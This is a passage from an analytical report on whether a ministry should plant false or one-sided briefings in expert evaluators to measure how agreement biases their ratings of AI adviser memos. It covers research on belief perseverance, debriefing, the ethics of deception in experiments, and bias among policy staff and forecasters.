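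| Correction after writing an explanation | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |

About half of the gap remained after a correction that discredited all of the evidence. Among students who had written an explanation, two-thirds remained. Each group had only ten students, and the extra effect of explaining is reliable only when the researchers combine this measure with two others. Students also gave their estimates in the same session as the correction, so the experiment doesn't show how long the beliefs lasted.

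Keeping such a belief can be reasonable. Anderson and colleagues point out that even a fictitious case may draw someone's attention to a real mechanism. For example, a firefighter who won't enter a burning building can't rescue anyone. But students who saw opposite cases became more confident in opposite conclusions, so they can't all have moved closer to the truth.

The mechanism also suggests that explaining a belief helps it last, because once a student has thought of a reason why risk-takers succeed, the reason still seems good after the case that prompted it has been withdrawn. A later experiment with firefighters, *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance*, found that the persistence of beliefs was correlated with which arguments came to mind.

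This is another reason for the ministry to keep arguments out of its briefings. It should also reconsider asking evaluators to list a memo's weaknesses after scoring it, because an evaluator whose briefing opposed the memo would be writing down reasons for the planted belief. Anderson and colleagues suggest that having people explain why the opposite might be true could counteract such a belief, though they didn't test this.

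#### Better debriefings

*Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (Clayton, Porter and colleagues, 2024) tested the standard debriefing that university ethics boards require. In one experiment, misinformation about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with unrelated content. Among people who read the debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than with unrelated content. The 5.9-point difference between the two misinformation groups has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the debriefing may have removed most of the effect or none of it.

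Standard debriefings worked more consistently for harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. This seems to conflict with the firefighter experiment, which also concerned a subject few students felt strongly about. The difference may be that researchers can tell people how toilets actually flush, whereas Anderson and colleagues told students that nobody on the team knew how risk-taking related to success. Like Anderson and colleagues, the ministry could tell evaluators that a trial never happened, but not whether licensing works.

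Clayton and colleagues then designed a stronger debriefing. It came right after participants had answered the main questions, included a detailed fact-check, and required them to tick a box affirming that they had seen false information for the purpose of research. In two experiments with 2,789 and 1,983 people, it made beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard version had no discernible effect. In another experiment, an early debriefing alone worked only for Democrats.

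Someone who has just ticked a box calling a claim false may repeat that answer without believing it, and Clayton and colleagues leave open whether the change was sincere or lasting. Some evidence on how long it lasts is encouraging. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, followed up 1,547 people a week after showing them fake news about COVID-19 and debriefing them in detail. False beliefs had declined, and the small effects on what people planned to do about their health had disappeared. Beliefs can also fade in a week without any correction, so the debriefing may not explain all of the change.

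### What the rules allow

The American Psychological Association (APA) permits deception if the benefits outweigh the risks and researchers have no reason to expect harm to participants, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's summary of the APA's ethics code. The APA has been revising the code, and its *Ethics Committee Presents* still referred to a draft in August 2026. The December 2024 draft, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), would allow deception only if other methods can't achieve the research's value, and never if severe distress is foreseeable. Researchers would have to explain the deception no later than immediately after collecting the data, and let participants withdraw their answers.

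Letting people withdraw is fair to them but can damage the experiment. Evaluators who believed a false briefing may be more embarrassed than those who doubted it, and so more likely to withdraw. If one briefing fooled more people than the other, the two groups would no longer be comparable.

US federal rules exempt some low-risk research with adults from the usual ethics review. The procedures must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect, according to the definition reproduced in Oregon State University's *benign behavioral interventions*. A study that misleads participants about its nature or purposes is exempt only if they agreed beforehand to being unaware or misled. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, argues in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that this agreement respects people's autonomy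 and that a review would add little because the risk is low.

Research that doesn't qualify can still be done, but it has to go through review. A study that plants false evidence on a subject its participants make decisions about might not qualify, even with their agreement, because a belief that survives debriefing could be a lasting adverse effect.

Experimental economists are stricter. Their leading journal, *Experimental Economics*, doesn't consider papers that involve deception. Vernon Smith, who helped establish the norm, wrote in 2017 that his real reason was moral. But Gneezy thinks the best argument for it is that people who learn that researchers lie may doubt the instructions in the next study, and the next researcher won't know how much they doubt them. Tim Cason, a former editor of the journal, half-jokingly said he might publish a paper that used deception but would then reject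 every later paper from the same laboratory.

In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008), Jamison, Karlan and Schechter deceived some participants, told them so, and invited them to another study. According to Gneezy, deceived participants were less likely to return, and many who did return behaved differently. He also cites a review by Ortmann and Hertwig, who agree that being deceived makes people suspicious but found little evidence that a laboratory's reputation makes others suspicious too.

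#### Is the knowledge worth the lie?

Gneezy would drop the ban and weigh the harms of deception against its benefits. He points out that economists already accept lying in audit studies, where researchers send people to apply for jobs or shop for cars to detect discrimination. These people don't want the job or the car, and they waste the time of a salesperson who never agreed to take part. But an employer who discriminates is unlikely to admit it in a survey, so a study without deception might not detect the discrimination.

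The ministry could make a similar defence. Evaluators can't report that they favour welcome advice if they don't know they do, and their ratings may influence policies that affect millions of people. Finding out whether they have this bias could justify giving them a false belief about auditing for a few minutes.

Baumrind objected to deception even where it does little visible harm. In the textbook's summary, she argued that it prevents truly informed consent, fails to respect participants' dignity, and makes them distrustful. Good intentions and a thorough debriefing don't answer the objection about consent, because participants have still taken part in something they didn't agree to.

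The defence is much stronger for one-sided evidence than for false evidence. Audit studies have no obvious honest substitute, but the ministry can usually find two real specialists who disagree. When it can, inventing a trial doesn't meet the psychologists' own requirement that no other method will work. If it can't find any, it can invent a country instead of a trial and tell evaluators that the country is fictitious.

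### Evaluators with real decisions to make

A student who leaves an experiment with a false belief about firefighters will rarely act on it, but an official who leaves with one about auditing may attend a meeting on the subject the next morning. In the invented study, switching the briefing moved beliefs by 60 percentage points, and agreement added 1 point to a score. If half of that difference in beliefs remained after the debriefing, as in the firefighter experiment, the two groups' ratings in their ordinary work would still differ by 0.3 points. An official might also repeat the belief to colleagues, who would not be debriefed.

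Working evaluators may also find it hard to refuse. Under the APA's draft code, researchers should consider their power over participants, and a ministry has more power over a panel it employs than a university has over online volunteers. The ministry will also need the panel again, and if sixty specialists discover that one of its documents was fake, they may reasonably doubt the next genuine one.

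The ratings can also do harm. Suppose the ministry approves an AI adviser if its memos average at least 7. When both briefings are equally common, half the ratings come from evaluators who agree, and the average is 6.8. If every memo came with a supporting briefing, 80% would agree, and the briefings would raise the average to 7.1, enough for the adviser to be approved.

Planted beliefs can also reverse the comparisons between memos that developers use to train a system. If memo A deserves half a point more than memo B, but A's evaluator believes an opposing briefing and B's evaluator believes a supporting one, B wins by half a point. When independent coin tosses assign the briefings, this happens in a quarter of comparisons. Counterbalanced briefings would mostly make the training data noisier, but if most briefings favoured assigned auditors, the system could learn to recommend them. Debriefing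 the evaluators afterwards wouldn't change scores that developers had already used.

### What the safeguards cost

The ministry can reduce the risk to real decisions by choosing a fictitious or low-stakes subject. Evaluators could rate advice to an invented country about auditing its developers. They would know that the facts were made up, so nobody would have to lie to them, and they would be less likely to act on those facts. But they may read the advice less critically, or care less about its conclusion, than they would at work. The firefighter experiment also shows that debriefing can fail even when the subject is low-stakes.

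Asking evaluators to agree in advance that the study may mislead them respects their autonomy, but it also makes them suspicious. If that lowered uptake from 60% to 40%, the ministry would need 2.25 times as many evaluators, or about 50 instead of 22 if each rated eight memos. Some evaluators would probably decline to take part. The coin toss would still make the two groups comparable, but the result would describe only specialists who don't mind being misled.

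Some economists avoid lying to participants by warning them that some of what they encounter may not be real. Gneezy describes an experiment by Eckel and Wilson, who told participants that they would play against both real and simulated opponents and be paid only for games against the real ones. The ministry could similarly tell evaluators that some briefings are genuine and some invented, without saying which. Evaluators would then have good reason to discount all of them, which would lower uptake further.

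Showing evaluators both briefings at the end doesn't weaken the results, because the ministry has already collected the scores. Following Clayton and colleagues, it should also ask evaluators to confirm what their original briefing left out, and it could have them write a short case for the other side. At 20 minutes each, this would cost about $3,000 for sixty specialists. But debriefing an evaluator after her first memo would reveal the design before she reads the other seven, and debriefing her before her colleagues have finished might reveal it to them. Waiting leaves the planted belief uncorrected for longer, so the ministry should run the whole study within a day or two and schedule no decisions on its subjects until everyone has seen both briefings. The ministry may need new evaluators to repeat the test, because the first group will know the method.

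Finally, the ministry should store the study's ratings separately, label each with its briefing, and keep them out of training data and approval decisions. The study would then cost $54,000 and supply only 48 ordinary ratings, because the ministry could safely reuse only the scores from the group without briefings, and half of those are for memos with planted errors. Evaluators may also try less hard if they know their scores won't affect any system, but telling them otherwise would be another lie.

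## Do planted beliefs act like the beliefs people already hold?

The ministry wants to correct its panel's ordinary ratings, but it measures the agreement effect with beliefs that evaluators picked up a few minutes earlier. An official who has argued for licensing for ten years holds that view differently from an opinion about auditors that she got from a one-page briefing. The ministry's correction will be too small if long-held beliefs affect ratings more than newly planted ones do, and too large if they affect ratings less.

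Convictions are usually stronger than planted beliefs, which should make the agreement effect larger, as it did for Koehler's graduate students. Dividing by uptake doesn't fully adjust for this. If an adviser is right 80% of the time, a Bayesian with a prior of 70% should rate welcome advice 27 points more likely to be correct than unwelcome advice. A prior of 99% is about two and a half times as far from 50%, so scaling the gap in proportion gives 66 points, but the Bayesian gap is 96.

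Convictions are also older. A view the evaluator has held for ten years won't fade while she is rating memos, as a planted belief might. She may have given speeches about licensing or built her career on it, so she has more to lose if a memo against her view is right. She has also practiced answering the usual objections, so she can quickly find fault with that memo. These differences should make convictions affect ratings more than planted beliefs do, mostly by lowering the ratings of unwelcome advice.

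Knowing more about a subject could make people's prior beliefs affect their judgments more or less. An official who knows a lot about licensing can think of specific reasons to doubt an unwelcome memo. But she can also check its claims directly, so she relies less on whether its conclusion sounds right. Someone who knows only what the briefing told her can't check the claims that way.

### Scientists who disagree about telepathy

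Koehler's second study tested convictions that people had held for years. According to the blogger Ersby's *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler mailed a report of an invented but realistic telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. He varied the quality of the experiment's methods, such as how well the experimenters separated the sender from the receiver, and whether the result supported telepathy. About 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics replied.

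Both groups gave higher ratings to reports that agreed with their beliefs. The effect was somewhat larger among sceptics, though that difference could be due to chance.

Koehler couldn't randomise what these scientists believed, but he avoided part of the problem in Schoar and Sun's trial, where one video gave better advice than the other. He changed the result and kept the methods the same, so reports that agreed with a scientist's beliefs were no better designed than reports that disagreed. He also had two opposing groups, and averaging them cancels out any preference for positive results that they share. For example, if everyone adds 1 point for agreement and half a point for any positive result, parapsychologists would rate the reports they agree with 1.5 points higher than the ones they don't, and sceptics would rate them 0.5 points higher. The average is 1 point, which is the effect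 of agreement alone.

The design doesn't remove differences in knowledge. A sceptic who knows how earlier telepathy experiments went wrong has reason to suspect a hidden flaw in a new one. Sceptics may also have been more certain, which would justify a larger gap. The larger effect among sceptics therefore doesn't show that they were more biased.

The sceptics may even have been better than the parapsychologists at judging methods. According to Ersby, the sceptics' written comments were less critical of the well-designed study than of the badly designed one, while the parapsychologists criticised both equally. This would fit the earlier point that well-informed evaluators can look more biased than others.

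Koehler's two studies used different people and topics, so we can't tell from them whether convictions have a larger effect than planted beliefs. But each study rules out an explanation that the other leaves open. Differences in knowledge can't explain the graduate students' ratings, because the experimenter gave them their beliefs. The practising scientists got no briefing, so they can't have been reacting to it when they gave their ratings.

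*Publication Prejudices* found a similar pattern in a task closer to the participants' usual work. In that study, 75 journal reviewers refereed manuscripts with identical procedures but different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical perspective.

### Policy staff and the minimum wage

In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) studied people much like the ministry's evaluators. They surveyed 2,878 staff at the World Bank and the Department for International Development (DfID), which ran Britain's foreign aid. Each respondent saw a table of four numbers showing how many cases got better and how many got worse, with and without a treatment, and chose which of two conclusions the table supported. The treatment was a skin cream for a fifth of respondents and an increase in the minimum wage for the rest.

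The numbers were the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly switched the column labels, so that the table showed an improvement for some respondents and a deterioration for others. Anyone who compared two of the numbers instead of working out the proportions would probably get the wrong answer. These are the shares who answered correctly:

| | Data showed improvement | Data showed deterioration | Overall |
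|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cream | 58% | 72% | 65% |
| Minimum wage | 41% | 48% | 45% |

Banuri and colleagues treat the 20-point drop as a sign of bias, but agreement alone can't explain it. If everyone with the minimum wage table had ignored the numbers and answered from their politics, about half would have been right, because the labels were switched at random. Reliably fewer than half were right, so many people must have used the misleading shortcut. They may have thought less carefully about a subject they already had opinions about. But the question was also harder to follow, because it concerned the incomes of the poorest 40% in different localities rather than whether a rash cleared up.

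The respondents' own views provide better evidence of an agreement effect. They placed themselves on a scale from 1 (incomes should be more equal) to 10 (larger differences are needed as incentives). Each step towards accepting inequality raised the chance of a correct answer by 1.4 percentage points when the data showed that a higher minimum wage reduced poor people's incomes, and lowered it by 1.6 points when the data showed the opposite. People at either end of the scale were therefore 6 or 7 points less accurate than people in the middle when the data contradicted their politics. Their politics made no detectable difference to their accuracy on the skin cream question.

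Respondents with degrees in economics or development were more accurate overall, but changing the table's subject to the minimum wage affected them about as much as it affected everyone else. This suggests that training helps people read a table without making them less sensitive to its subject.

The researchers asked about inequality near the end of the survey, after respondents had read the table. Someone who concluded that minimum wages hurt the poor might then have reported less support for equality. That would create the same pattern even if politics hadn't affected how anyone read the data. One puzzle probably wouldn't change people's politics much, but asking beforehand would have ruled this out.

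Misreading a table also differs from giving it a low rating. Banuri and colleagues did ask respondents to rate the study's quality out of 10, which is closer to what the ministry wants to know, but used the ratings as a control in their analysis. If people rate a study higher because they like its result, controlling for the rating could hide part of the agreement effect.

In a follow-up at a staff retreat, 81 DfID policy professionals answered a problem alone in the morning, and nearly all answered it again in pairs that afternoon. Accuracy rose by 12%. Discussion may have helped, but so may seeing the problem a second time.

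### Forecasters and their earlier opinions

Researchers can use forecasts made in ordinary work to check people's reactions against what happened later. In *Biased Inference due to Prior Beliefs*, Kapons and Kelly (2026) studied financial analysts and professional economic forecasters. They used an analyst's latest buy or sell recommendation for a share as her prior. If she then raised her growth forecast for the company, the new forecast fitted a "buy" recommendation and contradicted a "sell" one.

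In an earlier version of the paper, Kapons and Kelly (2022) compared average forecasts with growth over the next four years. About 60% of the change turned out to be excessive when revisions fitted the recommendation, compared with about 24% when they contradicted it.

The optimistic forecasts that analysts sometimes issue to please company managers don't seem to explain the difference. Analysts who recommended selling overreacted more to bad news than to good news, which would be unlikely to please managers. The difference was larger for small companies and undetectable for the biggest ones. The evidence about small companies is probably more ambiguous, like the blurry security-camera clips.

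The economic forecasters also overreacted more when a revision fitted their earlier view, for all 15 variables studied. This evidence is weaker because the researchers inferred each person's view from whether her previous forecast was above the median. Random errors could produce some of the same pattern. If a forecaster's previous forecast was already too high and she raised it again, she probably made another error in the same direction.

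None of these priors was assigned at random, so analysts who disagreed about a company may also have known different things about it. Kapons and Kelly also measured how much people changed their forecasts rather than how they rated the information, and the two can differ. *Experimental study on pre-service teachers‘ engagement with evidence* cites earlier research suggesting that teachers think less of evidence that contradicts their beliefs, yet still change their beliefs in its direction.

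#### Does identity make the difference?

Political identity can affect judgements that have little to do with politics. Duchin and Lee (2026), in *Forecasting in a Polarized World*, found that analysts made more pessimistic and less accurate earnings forecasts when their politics differed from those of the company's chief executive. The same analyst's forecasts varied with the executive's politics, so the result can't simply come from one party's supporters being more pessimistic in general. A briefing on licensing won't give anyone a political identity, so a study that relies on briefings would miss such an effect.

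But convictions don't always produce a large bias. In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill (2017) found that people learning about political facts changed their beliefs by about 73% as much as Bayes' rule required, and that their existing beliefs biased them only modestly.

A belief may affect how people treat evidence even if it has no link to their identity. Kapons and Kelly describe an experiment by Charness and Dave (2017) in which participants began with even odds between two possibilities and then saw signals that were right 70% of the time. Participants responded more strongly to signals that fitted the belief they had formed so far. This bias got smaller when the researchers gave them a financial interest in one of the possibilities, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that planted beliefs are weak because nobody cares about them. But in the experiment with jars and robots, agreement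 barely changed what people thought of their adviser.

### Who changes her mind

Experts may reject a briefing on a subject they know well. The ministry's estimate then describes only the evaluators whose beliefs the briefing changed, who are probably the least committed. The ministry can still report a range for the whole panel. Suppose the briefing changes the beliefs of 60% of the panel, and these evaluators add 1 point for agreement on average. If the other 40% add between 0 and 3 points on average, the average for the whole panel is between 0.6 and 1.8 points.

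Measuring uptake separately for different kinds of evaluators helps show whom the estimate describes. Suppose half the panel are newcomers and half are veterans, and uptake is 80% among newcomers and 40% among veterans. Two-thirds of the evaluators the estimate describes are then newcomers. The veterans who took up the planted belief may also differ from those who didn't, so weighting newcomers and veterans equally wouldn't make the estimate representative of the whole panel.

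An unfamiliar subject such as auditing makes this less likely but creates the opposite risk. An evaluator who knows nothing else about auditing may follow the briefing because she has no other way to judge the memo. In her normal work, she rates advice on licensing and can compare it with years of experience, so the study could overstate the agreement effect there.

To test for this, the ministry could give a random half of the panel ten pages of neutral facts about auditing before the briefing. Suppose the agreement effect, after dividing by each group's uptake, is 1 point without the facts and 0.6 with them. Ignorance would then account for much of the original effect. The facts mustn't favor either option or help readers find the planted errors. This test also compares two effects, so it would need hundreds of evaluators.

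### The case for artificial beliefs

Experimental economists have long had to defend experiments that don't resemble ordinary life. Vernon Smith (1976) argued in *Experimental economics* that the decisions of suitably motivated people in a laboratory can help develop and test theories of the whole economy. His method, *induced value*, uses payments to give people a reason to want something worthless in itself.

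In one of Smith's examples, the experimenter tells each buyer how much money they will earn from each unit of an abstract good. A buyer who will earn $3 from the second unit should buy it only for less than $3. Because the experimenter knows what everyone was told, the experimenter can calculate the price that economic theory predicts and compare it with the price the traders agree on. The good doesn't need to resemble a house or a share, because the experiment tests a theory about markets and doesn't measure the demand for houses.

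A researcher can defend planted beliefs in the same way. Suppose someone claims that professional training stops evaluators from letting their beliefs affect their ratings. If trained evaluators give the same memo different ratings after opposite briefings, and the exclusion assumption holds, the claim is wrong, even if the evaluators had never thought about auditors before.

The analogy is weak because a payment gives nearly everyone a reason to want the good, but a briefing may not persuade anyone, so the researcher still has to measure whether participants believe it. The jars of coloured balls are closer to induced value, but the negative result from them doesn't show that officials would treat an adviser on licensing the same way.

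The defence also applies only to whether the agreement effect exists. To correct its panel's ratings, the ministry needs to know how large the effect is when evaluators have convictions.

### Studying both kinds of belief together

The ministry could narrow the gap by varying the strength of the planted belief. It could give some evaluators the opinion of one specialist and others the shared opinion of several, provided that it can find real specialists on both sides. Suppose the weaker pair of briefings leaves beliefs 20 percentage points apart and the stronger pair leaves them 60 points apart. If ratings differ by 0.2 and 0.6 points, the effect is proportional to the difference in belief over this range. If they differ by 0.1 and 0.6, the effect grows faster than the difference in belief, and a simple extrapolation would probably underestimate the effect of stronger convictions. Neither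 result would show what identity or long practice adds.

The ministry could also use true information to shift convictions slightly. It might tell some supporters of licensing about a scheme that worked and others about one that failed, choosing schemes unrelated to the details of the memo. *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can* (HWS News, 2025) describes research by psychologist Stephanie Anglin suggesting that people are more willing to change their beliefs when the evidence is of high quality. Everyone would receive accurate information, though the ministry should show them both cases afterwards.

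Small shifts in belief are expensive to study. If the two groups' beliefs end up only 10 points apart, and ratings change by 1 point over the full range of belief, the ministry has to detect a difference of 0.1 points instead of 0.6. That takes 36 times as many ratings, or about 790 people rating eight memos each, at a cost of about $710,000. Banuri and colleagues recruited several times that many policy staff, but their survey took 30 to 40 minutes, while rating eight memos would take each person six hours.

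The most direct comparison would have people with convictions and people with planted beliefs rate the same reports. As in Koehler's second study, the ministry could write a fictitious report on a licensing scheme and reverse its result while keeping its methods the same. Specialists who already have a view would read it without a briefing. Newcomers with no view would first read a briefing for or against licensing. An invented set of average ratings might look like this:

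| Evaluators | Report finds fewer accidents | Report finds no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists who favour licensing | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Specialists who oppose licensing | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Newcomers briefed in favour | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Newcomers briefed against | 6.2 | 6.8 |

The two groups of specialists rate each report 1.6 points apart, and the two groups of newcomers rate it 0.6 points apart. Suppose the specialists' beliefs are 80 percentage points apart and the newcomers' are 60 points apart. The ratings then differ by 2 points per 100 percentage points of belief among specialists and by 1 point among newcomers, so convictions go with twice as large a difference in ratings for the same difference in belief.

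That could be because of the specialists' convictions, the knowledge behind them, or something else, such as a habit of using more of the rating scale. To find out, the ministry could brief the same specialists on auditing, where they have no convictions, and have them rate reports on that subject. If the effect is again 2 points, specialists probably respond more strongly to any belief. If it is only 1, their convictions or knowledge about licensing probably account for the difference. In that case, the ministry could use a larger correction when its panel rates advice on licensing, but it would need to repeat the comparison on other subjects before applying it there.
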